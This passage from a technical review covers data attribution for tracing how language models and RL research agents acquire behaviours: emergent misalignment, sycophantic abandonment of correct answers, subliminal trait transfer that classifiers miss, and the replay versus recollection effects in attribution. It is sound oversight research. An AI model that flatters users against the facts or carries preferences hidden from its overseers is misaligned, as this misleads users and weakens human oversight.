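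Targeted removal was generally no better than random removal, and often worse. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet models trained without the top 10% of examples used such wording as often as before. Filtering clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusal.

Poor ranking methods could produce the same result, so Rosser and Lee also tested the methods on a data mixture in which the cause was known. They combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

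| Method | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC barely beat random removal even here, so its failure on the broad behaviours is not very informative. The failures of the probe and the judge are more informative, because both methods worked when there was a distinct set of examples to find.

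Rosser and Lee also ran a test that did not depend on any ranking. They trained the model only on coding problems, which should contain very few conversations about feelings or politics. Every behaviour except refusal still became more common, although bold formatting and validating feelings rose less. Adding the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding data brought refusal back. Attribution could therefore find examples that caused refusal, but the other behaviours did not depend on examples that displayed them.

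Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. The effect may come from small contributions across all the data, or the behaviours may already belong to an assistant persona that the model learned earlier and that almost any fine-tuning brings out. The second explanation has some support, because starting the earlier model's reasoning with "Okay, " moved its answers towards those of the fine-tuned model on nearly every behaviour, again except refusal. RL could bring out a research agent's existing preferences in the same way.

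### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a tendency with no obvious source examples. Blank, Ying and colleagues asked models factual questions that the models could answer correctly, then challenged the answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

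Almost nothing in the roughly 260,000 preference pairs resembled this behaviour. Only 11 conversations included a factual correction by the user, and none of those showed a model giving up a correct answer. Accepted and rejected responses agreed with users at nearly the same rate, 5.9% and 6.4%. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was the accepted one 10.6% of the time.

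The cause was the choice of models that wrote the responses. In about half the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every accepted response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on only these pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping all their labels reduced it to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models with different pairs of response writers. The log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy, where $s_C$ is the rate for the writer of the accepted responses and $s_R$ is the rate for the writer of the rejected ones.

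They also applied Goodfire's probe method, and removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy. A second method selected 25,000 pairs that should have increased sycophancy, but training on them had almost the same effect as training on 25,000 random pairs. Training on a random sample of 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the dataset, reproduced the full effect.

This last finding does not by itself rule out a small set of responsible pairs, because a large random sample would include many of them. The case for a widespread cause also depends on the failure of the two selection methods. One of them had worked on a different behaviour in the previous generation of OLMo, so a general weakness in that method is less likely to explain its failure here.

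Even the training stage to which researchers attribute sycophancy depends on how they measure it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models on three other sycophancy benchmarks. The SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the later preference-trained checkpoints. On a benchmark that tests whether models abandon correct answers in mathematics and medicine, OLMo 3's score rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference training. Blank and colleagues measured a similar behaviour in the same model with different questions and challenges, and found that it more than doubled. Two reasonable target functions for the same research preference could likewise lead researchers to attribute it to different parts of training.

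*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only weak support in three datasets of human judgments for the standard explanation of sycophancy, that people reward agreement. The preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. When people did prefer the more agreeable response, agreement was often appropriate.

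Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with GRPO on rewards from an LLM judge. Inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they suppressed them. The researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, the experiment changed only the reward rubric, and every rollout passed on a little of its effect, so the rubric was the place to look for the cause.

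### From a feature to the documents that activate it

Attribution can also start from features inside the model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into many features, which are often recognisable, and found some that became stronger as models became misaligned. Strengthening one of them in a well-behaved 27-billion-parameter Gemma model made 62% of its answers misaligned, so these features can cause the behaviour.

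To find out where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated them. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces. However, a document can activate a feature without having created it, and retraining the models without such documents was too expensive. The researchers also had to search a public substitute for the models' pre-training data, which the developers have not published.

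Vetter and colleagues tested a narrower claim by fine-tuning on the retrieved documents. The human-written text did not reliably produce misalignment, even after another model had tidied it into answers to prompts. When a model wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents, Gemma fine-tuned on those pairs gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for pairs inspired by random documents. The subject matter therefore contributed, but only in text that a model had written. These results don't show that the original documents gave the model its features during pre-training.

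### Traits that the data do not show

Text written by one model can pass a trait to another model fine-tuned on it, even when the text is unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After anything other than numbers was removed, a student model was fine-tuned on the rest and became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect also occurred with code and written reasoning, and neither people nor LLM classifiers could reliably detect the trait in the data.

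The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why, and a version for squared error is short. Suppose the teacher's weights are $\theta_0+\delta$, with $\delta$ small, and the student starts at $\theta_0$. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A gradient step that imitates the teacher moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, and

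$$\delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher in weight space, whatever the input is about.

An agent that learns from its own text always shares its starting weights with the model that wrote it. But if the two models are identical, imitation has no consistent effect, because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. In GRPO, the advantages give the update its direction. Hidden transfer is a greater concern when a different version of the agent wrote the text. For example, developers might collect code from an agent whose prompt contains a library of past experiments, then fine-tune the agent on that code without the library. If the library had made the agent prefer LayerNorm, the code might pass on some of that preference even where it never uses LayerNorm. The experiments on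 animal preferences do not show how strong this effect would be.

A preference acquired through subliminal learning may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on the outputs of a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At its peak, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% when they removed that prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model. They found no effect when they trained all the weights, though the effect does appear with a suitable learning rate and much more data. An overseer who used a different prompt from the one in training could easily miss such a preference.

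Since attribution scores do not depend on what a text is about, they might find data that a content filter would miss. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models and three animals per model. They scored number sequences with EK-FAC and two simpler gradient methods, then trained new students on the highest- and lowest-scoring tenths of the data.

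EK-FAC worked reasonably well on individual tokens. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on the 10% of tokens it scored highest produced the same preference for dogs as training on all of them. Scores for whole sequences were much less reliable, and in three of the nine cases EK-FAC could not separate influential sequences from the rest. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that the signal is in a few tokens scattered over many sequences, so averaging over a sequence hides it. If a preference is spread across an agent's episodes in the same way, no individual episode would stand out.

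### Concentrated and diffuse causes

A cause is *concentrated* if a small share of the training examples accounts for most of the behaviour, and *diffuse* if many examples each contribute a little. Lecture notes from MIT describe how weak correlations can together change a behaviour even when none of the examples is about it.

In the run by Si and colleagues, the log-odds of the two favoured ideas rose by about 3 over roughly 8,700 episodes. If 87 episodes had caused the whole rise, training without them would leave the share of favoured ideas near its original 40%. If all the episodes had contributed equally, removing any 87 would lower the log-odds by about 0.03 and the share from 93.0% to 92.8%. In the second case, even a perfect attribution method would still produce a ranking, but reading the top-ranked episodes would not explain the preference.

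A comparison with random removal helps to distinguish a concentrated cause from a diffuse one. If the cause is concentrated, the behaviour should fall much faster when developers remove top-ranked examples than when they remove random ones. If it falls at the same rate, the cause may be diffuse or the ranking may be poor. Developers can check whether the ranking method works by testing it on a behaviour planted in the data, like the one Nautiyal used with GRPO. Training on data that contain no examples of the behaviour, as Rosser and Lee did with coding problems, avoids the need for a ranking.

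Some causes can be described briefly even though they are spread across many training examples. The sycophancy in OLMo 3 came largely from the choice of two response writers, although no short list of pairs explained it. Goodfire got its largest reduction, 84%, by removing all pairs that involved four of the 20 models that wrote the responses. In the run by Si and colleagues, the common factor might be that simple ideas crashed less often. An overseer could test this by improving the executor until complex ideas ran as reliably as simple ones, then repeating the training with several seeds. If the collapse onto two ideas no longer occurred, the overseer would have found its cause without having to identify which episodes were responsible.

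## What changes when the agent's earlier choices produced its later data?

Deleting a sentence from a web corpus leaves the other sentences unchanged, but removing one of an agent's own experiments can change which experiments it runs later. In the run by Si and colleagues, the update from a successful LayerNorm experiment in epoch 3 could make LayerNorm proposals slightly more likely in epoch 4. Without that update, the model would have proposed a slightly different batch of ideas, received different results and learned different things from them.

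An episode can therefore influence the final agent both by changing its weights directly and by changing, through those weights, which data it collects later. *RL-IF* (2026) calls these the optimization effect and the sampling effect. The attribution methods described so far estimate only the optimization effect. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) works out how much leaving out the sampling effect can matter and when training logs contain enough information to correct for it.

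### Replay and recollection

Rege treats training as a series of rounds. In each round, the learner collects data and then updates its weights. The distribution of the data may depend on the learner's current weights and on all the data so far. To remove an episode, Rege multiplies its contribution to the update by zero. The episode stays in the history, so if later prompts quote its result, they still do so after the removal. This definition therefore covers an experiment's influence through the weights but not through the prompt.

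Let $h$ be the history up to and including the episode, and let $c$ be a possible continuation, meaning all the data that the learner collects afterwards. Let $f(h,c)$ be the final value of the target function after normal training on these data, and $f_-(h,c)$ its final value after training on the same data without the episode's update. The *replay effect* is

$$f_-(h,c)-f(h,c).$$

This is the quantity that unrolled differentiation and MAGIC estimate, since both hold the rest of the data fixed.

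The *recollection effect* allows the changed learner to collect its own later data. Let $P(c\mid h)$ be the probability that the normal learner goes on to collect $c$, and $P_-(c\mid h)$ the probability for a learner that skipped the episode's update. The recollection effect is

$$\sum_c P_-(c\mid h)\,f_-(h,c)-\sum_c P(c\mid h)\,f(h,c).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_c P(c\mid h)f_-(h,c)$ splits it into two parts:

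$$\underbrace{\sum_c P(c\mid h)\big[f_-(h,c)-f(h,c)\big]}_{\text{expected replay effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_c\big[P_-(c\mid h)-P(c\mid h)\big]f_-(h,c)}_{\text{sampling effect}}.$$

Rege proves the corresponding result for a small change in the weight of the episode's update. The influence under recollection is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{replay influence}\mid h\big]+\sum_c\dot P(c\mid h)\,f(h,c),$$

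where $\dot P(c\mid h)$ is the rate at which the probability of $c$ rises as the update's weight increases. These rates sum to zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1. The last term therefore depends only on differences between continuations. It is zero if the episode has no effect on which data come next, or if every continuation leads to the same final preference. It is large if the episode makes some continuations much more likely and those continuations end in an unusually strong or weak preference.

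The history $h$ must end at the episode. Conditioning on the whole log would hold the later data fixed and give the replay effect again. Conditioning on a shorter history would average over different episodes that might have occurred in that round.

If the later data do not depend on the learner, then $P_-=P$ and the recollection effect equals the expected replay effect. The GRPO stage in *Scientist World*, for example, trained only on ideas that already had measured scores, so skipping the update for one idea could not change which ideas came later. The median score of the agent's ideas on held-out papers still rose from 84 to 106 during this stage, on a scale where 0 matches the method in the original paper.

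Rege classifies attribution methods by three choices, one of which is how they treat later data. Another is the unit that a method removes, such as a dataset item, a whole rollout or a single occurrence of an interaction. The same LayerNorm proposal in epochs 3 and 60 counts as two occurrences because it updates two different learners. The third choice is the quantity to explain, which could be the final model's behaviour, a nearby checkpoint's behaviour or the total reward. Two methods that differ in any of these choices can give the same episode different scores without either being wrong. Rege's own analysis concerns a single occurrence, full recollection and the final model's behaviour.

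GRPO makes the choice of unit less obvious because a rollout's reward also enters the mean and standard deviation used to calculate advantages for its group. An overseer who removes one rollout has to decide whether to recalculate the other rollouts' advantages. Leaving them unchanged removes only the rollout's own gradient, while recalculating them also removes its effect on how the update treated the rest of the group.

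### A two-round example

A *bandit* is a simple RL problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and receives a reward. Rege uses two arms that each pay 1 or 0. The learner chooses arm 1 with probability $p$. After it chooses arm $A$ and receives reward $R$, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\eta R\times\begin{cases}\ \ 1/p & \text{if } A=1,\\ -1/(1-p) & \text{if } A=0.\end{cases}$$

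Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm gives a larger update to an arm that the learner rarely tries.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Rege's paper. Arm 1 stands for LayerNorm experiments and arm 0 for all others. The step size $\eta$ is 0.5, and $p$ starts at 0.5. Arm 1 yields a reward with probability 0.6 and arm 0 with probability 0.4. In round 1 the learner tries arm 1 and receives a reward. The log-odds of $p$ rise from 0 to $0.5/0.5=1$, so $p$ becomes 0.731. Without this update, $p$ would still be 0.5. The target function is the value of $p$ after round 2.

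| Result of round 2 | Probability with round 1 | Probability without it | Final $p$ with round 1 | Final $p$ without it | Replay effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.439 | 0.300 | 0.843 | 0.731 | −0.112 |
| Arm 1 does not pay | 0.292 | 0.200 | 0.731 | 0.500 | −0.231 |
| Arm 0 pays | 0.108 | 0.200 | 0.298 | 0.269 | −0.029 |
| Arm 0 does not pay | 0.161 | 0.300 | 0.731 | 0.500 | −0.231 |

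If arm 1 gives a reward again in round 2, removing round 1 changes the final preference by −0.11 under replay. The replay effect averages −0.16 over the four possible results, weighted by their probabilities in the normal run. Under recollection, the average final preference falls from 0.734 to 0.523, a change of −0.21. The remaining −0.05 is the sampling effect, which arises because a learner that skipped round 1 would choose arm 1 less often in round 2 and so have fewer chances to be rewarded for it.

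Replay misses a quarter of the total effect here, and an overseer with a single log would not see even the average replay effect. The replay effect in that log could be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.23, depending on how round 2 turned out.

Gradient-based estimates would add a separate error because they extrapolate in a straight line from a very small change in the weight of round 1. This gives −0.13 for expected replay and −0.18 for recollection, instead of −0.16 and −0.21. The error would remain even if the method accounted perfectly for the later data.

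### Why better replay estimates are not enough

Rege proves that an overseer cannot, in general, recover the sampling effect by running more replay calculations. The proof assumes an ideal source of replay information, which contains the probability of every possible continuation in the normal run and, for each continuation, the final value of the target function for every weight the episode's update could have had.

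The proof then constructs training processes that agree on all of this information but have different recollection effects. The learner's state $\theta$ is a single number, which is 0 after a normal first round and −1 if the learner skips that round's update. In round 2, the learner observes 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma$ is a fixed property of the environment. The learner's final state, which is also the target, equals this observation.

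In the normal run $\theta$ is 0, so the observation is 1 half the time for every value of $\gamma$. Fixing the observation also fixes the final state, so the replay effect is always zero. The recollection effect is $\sigma(-\gamma)-\tfrac12$, which is −0.38 when $\gamma=2$ and +0.38 when $\gamma=-2$. We could not distinguish these two environments from a log of normal runs, however long.

The missing information is how the later data would change if the learner changed. An overseer can get it by running a changed learner, or by knowing the mechanism that connects the learner's weights to its later data.

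### When the two effects have opposite signs

Rege also proves that replay can get the direction of an effect wrong, but the paper's informal explanation does not fit the bandit's update rule. The explanation describes a learner that tries the worse arm, receives nothing and therefore moves towards the better one. The rule multiplies the whole update by $R$, so a reward of zero leaves $p$ unchanged and removing the round has no effect under either definition. Under GRPO, a failed idea does push the policy away from similar ideas when others in its group succeed.

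The proof in the appendix uses a first round in which arm 1 pays. The learner starts with $p=0.25$, and a step size of $(\ln 3)/4$, about 0.27, brings $p$ to exactly 0.5. Arm 1 always pays and arm 0 nearly always does. The step size in round 2 is greater than 1. Rege shows that the signs differ whenever arm 0's payoff rate is close enough to 1. A payoff rate of 0.9 and a second step size of 1.5 are sufficient, and they give these results:

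| Result of round 2 | Probability with round 1 | Probability without it | Final $p$ with round 1 | Final $p$ without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Arm 0 pays | 0.450 | 0.675 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Arm 0 does not pay | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

If arm 1 gives a reward in round 2, the learner that skipped round 1 ends with the stronger preference for arm 1. Its update is much larger because it is divided by a lower probability of choosing that arm. This case outweighs the other two rows, so the expected replay effect of removing round 1 is +0.006. But the learner that skipped round 1 is also half as likely to choose arm 1 in round 2, and that choice almost entirely determines the final preference, so the recollection effect is −0.227.

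Round 1 raised the average final preference for arm 1 from 0.30 to 0.52, but an overseer who relied on replay would conclude that it had slightly weakened that preference. This shows that a sign error is possible, but the example is too extreme to show that such errors are common. A single reward in round 2 moves $p$ from 0.5 to 0.95, and developers of language models normally avoid updates that large.

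### Recovering the effect from logs

The impossibility result applies when an overseer does not know how the learner's weights affect its later data. For many RL systems, part of this mechanism is known exactly, because the weights determine the probability of every action. Rege considers systems in which the probability of each round's data has the form

$$D(x\mid\text{history})\;\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\;R(r\mid x,a,\text{history}),$$

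where $x$ is the context, such as a prompt, $a$ is the action and $r$ is the reward. Only the middle factor depends on the weights $\theta$. The contexts and rewards may depend on anything that has already happened, including the learner's past actions, but not on its weights in any other way.

The unknown factors $D$ and $R$ then cancel when the probability of a continuation for the changed learner is divided by its probability for the normal one:

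$$\Lambda(c)=\frac{P_-(c\mid h)}{P(c\mid h)}=\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\theta_s^-}(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s\mid x_s)}.$$

Here $t$ is the episode's round, $T$ is the last round, and $\theta_s^-$ are the weights that replay gives in round $s$ without the episode's update. The average final preference of the changed learner is then

$$\sum_c P(c\mid h)\,\Lambda(c)\,f_-(h,c),$$

which is an average over normal runs with each one reweighted by $\Lambda$. This technique is called *importance sampling*.

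In the first bandit example, $\Lambda$ is $0.5/0.731=0.68$ if the learner chose arm 1 in round 2 and $0.5/0.269=1.86$ if it chose arm 0. The weighted average over normal runs is 0.523, which equals the value under recollection. Calculating this average doesn't require knowing the true payoff rates, because the logged rewards already reflect them.

The method also needs a known update rule and a target function that the overseer can calculate. The log-odds of a kind of proposal under a fixed prompt can serve as the target function, since they depend only on the weights. Every continuation that the changed learner could produce must also be possible in the normal run. Language models give every text some probability, but a sampler that discards unlikely tokens can break this condition.

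Rege's result assumes that the overseer knows the full distribution of normal continuations from the same history, but a real training run provides only one continuation. In the bandit example, the true value is 0.52, and reweighting a single continuation gives an estimate between 0.34 and 0.93, depending on the result of round 2. These estimates are correct on average, but an overseer with one continuation has only one estimate and can't average over the others.

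### Why the ratios fail for long text

The variance is much worse for a research agent, because each action is a long text. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so $\Lambda$ has a factor for every token in every later rollout. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give a formula for the variance of such a product over $H$ tokens, assuming that the factors are independent:

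$$\prod_{t=1}^{H}(1+\chi_t^2)-1.$$

The term $\chi_t^2$ is the average squared relative difference between the two models' probabilities for token $t$. If it is 0.001 for every token, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 3%, the variance is 0.67 for a text of 512 tokens and about 3,600 for one of 8,192 tokens, the longest rollout that Si and colleagues allowed.

Removing one episode may change the model far less than that. But a pre-training epoch in that run had 128 rollouts, and an episode at the start of training can influence 67 later epochs. If every rollout had the maximum length, $\Lambda$ would have about 70 million factors. Even with a $\chi_t^2$ of one in a million, which is a typical difference of 0.1%, the variance would be about $3\times10^{30}$.

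The *effective sample size* expresses this as the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) defines it for weights $w_1,\dots,w_B$ as

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

When the weights average 1, $B$ logged runs are roughly as informative as $B/(1+v)$ runs of the changed learner, where $v$ is the variance of the weights. If $v$ is 3,600, an overseer would need about 3,600 logged runs to learn as much as from one run of the changed learner.

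The failure can also be hard to notice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the true variance rises from 73,000 at 32 steps to 5.8 billion at 64. However, the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because episodes with enormous weights were too rare to appear in the sample. An overseer could therefore see moderate weights and a stable estimate that was badly wrong.

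Calculating the probabilities more precisely does not help if the logs lack the relevant texts, as happened in simulations for *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025). The weights were exact, but unless the two models were very similar, the original model's chance of producing a text typical of the new model fell from more than 80% at 25 tokens to less than 1% at 400. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls the general problem the "curse of horizon" and notes that it restricts this kind of estimate to policies very close to the one that collected the data.

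RL training avoids these enormous products with approximations. Standard GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token and ignores the ratios of the tokens before it. Zhang and colleagues explain that this keeps the variance low but biases the gradient. They propose multiplying the ratios only up to the current token, which removes the bias and has lower variance than the product over the whole text. This works because the gradient for a token does not depend on the probabilities of later tokens. The same shortcut does not work for an attribution estimate, because the final preference depends on every later rollout as a whole.

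Comparing the probabilities of kinds of proposal, rather than complete texts, gives more manageable ratios, but the kind alone does not determine the reward or the gradient. Suppose removing the episode changes the learner's share of LayerNorm proposals from 50% to 49%, a ratio of 0.98. If the removal also changes how the agent words those proposals, and the new wording is easier to implement, the ratio does not reflect that change.

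### Small updates and short horizons

The sampling effect may be small enough to ignore. For the two-armed bandit, Rege proves a limit on the difference between the influence under recollection and the expected replay influence. With a constant step size $\eta$ and $n$ rounds after the episode, the difference is at most

$$\frac{L_f}{16c^3}\,(n\eta)^2,$$

where $L_f$ limits how fast the target function changes with $p$. The result requires $p$ to stay between $c$ and $1-c$ and the step size to be at most $c/(1-c)$. For a fixed number of rounds, the difference shrinks with the square of the step size, while the replay effect itself shrinks only in proportion to it.

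Repeating the first bandit example with a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.5 gives an expected replay effect of −0.0243 and a recollection effect of −0.0249. The sampling effect falls from 25% of the total to 2.5%.

This is less reassuring for a long run, because the bound also grows with the square of the number of rounds. If a developer halves the step size but trains for twice as many rounds, the bound stays the same while each episode's direct effect halves. A run that takes a preference from 40% to 93% involves a lot of learning in total, even if each update is small. The proof also relies on details of the bandit's update rule, so it gives no numerical guarantee for a language model trained with GRPO.

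Another approximation allows the removal to affect the later data for only a few rounds. For the next $L$ rounds, the changed learner chooses its own actions. After that, the data come from the normal learner's distribution, but the changed learner continues to train on them until the end. Setting $L=0$ gives the expected replay effect, and setting $L=T-t$ gives full recollection. Rege shows that the error in the estimated influence is at most

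$$B\sum_{s=t+L+1}^{T} S_s\,V_s\prod_{u=t+1}^{s-1}\rho_u.$$

$B$ limits how far the episode can move the weights, and $\rho_u$ limits how much the update in round $u$ can amplify an existing difference between the two learners. $S_s$ limits how strongly the data in round $s$ respond to such a difference, and $V_s$ limits how much the result of that round can change the expected final preference.

The amplification factors largely determine whether a short horizon is enough. Suppose training has 68 rounds, the episode occurs in the first, and the other quantities are constant. If each update shrinks an existing difference by 10% ($\rho_u=0.9$), looking ten rounds ahead reduces the bound to 35% of its value for replay. If differences neither shrink nor grow, looking ten rounds ahead reduces the bound only to 85% of that value. In the bandit, a difference in log-odds never grows under the conditions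 for small steps. In a neural network, a difference can persist where the loss is flat and grow where the loss curves downwards.

Methods that score only the most recent rollouts, usually for their effect on a nearby checkpoint, can be seen as approximations of this kind. They may work well for explaining what an agent learned recently. A collapse that an experiment started early in training is harder to explain, because most of that experiment's effect on later sampling could come after the horizon.

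### Do research agents meet the condition?

The requirement that the learner affect later data only through its actions still matters even if the ratios are unusable. It determines whether the logs contain the necessary information and which parts of the system an overseer would have to rerun to measure the recollection effect.

The runs by Si and colleagues meet the condition. Each task's prompt stayed the same, training updated only the ideator, and a separate executor wrote the code. The ideator's weights could therefore affect an experiment only through the text of the idea. The side trial that added earlier ideas to the prompt also qualifies, because the condition allows contexts to depend on past actions.

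Lin and colleagues' system has more feedback but can still qualify. During training, they periodically run some of the proposals that the research world model rates highest and add the measured results to its records. They also use earlier proposals and their predicted results to build new training prompts. The agent's choices therefore change both its later rewards and its later prompts. But the world model is frozen and a separate builder writes the code, so the choices have these effects only through the text of the agent's proposals, which a log can store.

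However, Rege's definition of removal gives an incomplete answer for this system. It skips the update from a LayerNorm proposal but leaves any record of the proposal's result in the world model's context, where that record can still affect the rewards of other proposals. To measure the experiment's total effect, an overseer also has to remove the record.

The condition can fail when a single model both proposes experiments and writes their code. Suppose the log records only the idea as the action. Training may also improve the model's coding, so the same idea could crash in epoch 3 and succeed in epoch 60. The reward then depends on the weights in a way that the probability of the idea does not capture. If an early episode taught the model to write more reliable code, complex ideas might succeed more often and the drift towards simple ones might slow, but an analysis of the ideas alone would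 miss this effect.

A more complete log can solve the problem. In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), the trained policy's action is the code edit itself, and its next prompt contains the current code and a record of recent experiments. The probability of the edit then accounts for the model's coding ability. Using one model for both jobs can therefore meet the condition if the log includes everything the model writes and each token's probability. But the extra tokens make the ratios even less stable.

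*SCOPE* (2026) trains one model to set tasks and another to solve them, but it uses a frozen copy of the original model as the judge that scores the answers, so removing an earlier episode from training would not change the judge. If the judge shared the learner's weights, removing the episode could change the scores of answers that stayed the same. The logged scores would not show the size of that change, but an overseer with access to the weights could calculate it by running the altered judge on those answers.

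Some systems also let the learner influence which problems it works on. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes methods that replace a fixed set of tasks with tasks generated by a model, while the environment and the verifier remain external. In *CompassPlay* (2026), the model that proposes tasks can share weights with the model that solves them, as in its coding experiments. The context then depends on the weights, unless the log records the generated task as another action. This could reinforce a research agent's existing preferences. For example, an agent that favoured normalization experiments might choose problems where normalization matters, and so collect more evidence in favour of those experiments.

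The log may not record other influences. A developer might try out a checkpoint informally, dislike its proposals and lower the learning rate or stop the run early. Later training then depends on the weights through the developer's judgment, and nobody has a probability for that judgment. An overseer could still restart from the saved checkpoint without the episode's update and let the changed agent collect new data, but would have to decide whether the developer in this second run should respond to the agent's new proposals or repeat the original decisions.

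## What have attribution methods achieved in reinforcement learning?

Several groups have built attribution methods for agents that collect their own training data. They tested these methods on small simulated tasks, such as teaching a robot to walk, and on language models. They mainly used the attribution scores to find and remove harmful data, which usually made training faster. They paid much less attention to explaining why an agent had learned a particular behavior.

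### Scoring data within one round

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies proximal policy optimization (PPO), the RL method on which GRPO builds. In each round of PPO training, the agent collects a batch of data, updates its weights on it several times and then discards the batch. The objective has the same clipped form as GRPO's, but the advantages come from a *critic*, a second network that predicts future reward. An action has a positive advantage if it led to more reward than the critic predicted.

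An agent's weights can't affect data that it has already collected, so the data are fixed within a round. Hu and colleagues therefore scored each item only for its effect on the updates in its own round. Their items are *transitions*, each made up of a state, the action the agent took there and the reward that followed. The score of transition $z_i$ is

$$I_i=\sum_{j:\,z_i\in B_j}\nabla f(\theta_j)^\top\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_j),$$

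where $B_j$ is the part of the batch that update $j$ used and $L$ is the PPO objective. This is essentially TracIn restricted to one round. Training increases $L$, so a positive score means that the transition raised $f$.

To explain a single action $a$ in state $s$, they used the target $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which has the same form as the log-probability of a research proposal. To measure performance, they used

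$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)\big],$$

averaged over the round's own batch. This target rises when actions with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages become less likely. At the start of a round, its gradient equals the average policy gradient of the batch, so a transition gets a negative score when its own update opposes the average one.

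Hu and colleagues checked the advantages in FrozenLake, a small grid world, by running many new simulations from the same states and actions. Many of the lowest-scoring transitions had advantages with large errors and the wrong sign, so the critic's estimates favoured bad moves or penalised good ones. The rest of the batch was accurate enough to reveal these errors.

A filter based on this method removes some of the negatively scored transitions in each round before training. Across six simulated tasks, the filtered runs needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO. These figures use the best removal rate for each task, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. Removing the same amount of data at random made training worse. The filter also worked in training GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text. It removed about half the data in each round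 and cut the total running time to roughly a quarter.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. A score measures how a transition affected the updates at the time, but it doesn't show how the final agent would have differed without that transition.

### How one driving habit formed

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to tracing a research preference. In a driving simulation, the agent learned to slow down when it was close behind another car. Hu and colleagues scored each round's transitions by their influence on the probability of slowing down in one such situation, then examined how the highest-scoring transitions changed as the habit formed.

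Early in training, the top transitions were those in which the agent slowed down and got a positive advantage, or did something else and got a negative one, almost regardless of the traffic situation. Later, most of the top transitions came from situations like the target, with another car close ahead. Once the agent had established the habit, nearly all scores were close to zero and the ranking was mostly noise.

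They measured the change with a quantity called roughness. Let $\tilde I_i$ be the rescaled score of transition $i$, and let $w_{ij}$ be larger when the states of transitions $i$ and $j$ are more alike. The roughness is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(\tilde I_i-\tilde I_j)^2}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}},$$

which is low when similar situations have similar scores. It was high at first, fell sharply when the top transitions began to cluster, and then stayed low.

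If research preferences form in the same way, an overseer would learn little from scoring only the last few epochs of a collapsed run, when the preference had stopped changing, and more from scoring the epochs in which it was growing. Early scores could also mislead the overseer about why the preference formed, because a successful normalization experiment might at first strengthen short, simple proposals of every kind and only later affect LayerNorm proposals in particular.

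The driving experiment describes which data pushed the agent towards the habit in each round. The removal experiments used the return target, so they do not test whether the habit would have been weaker without the transitions that scored highest for it.

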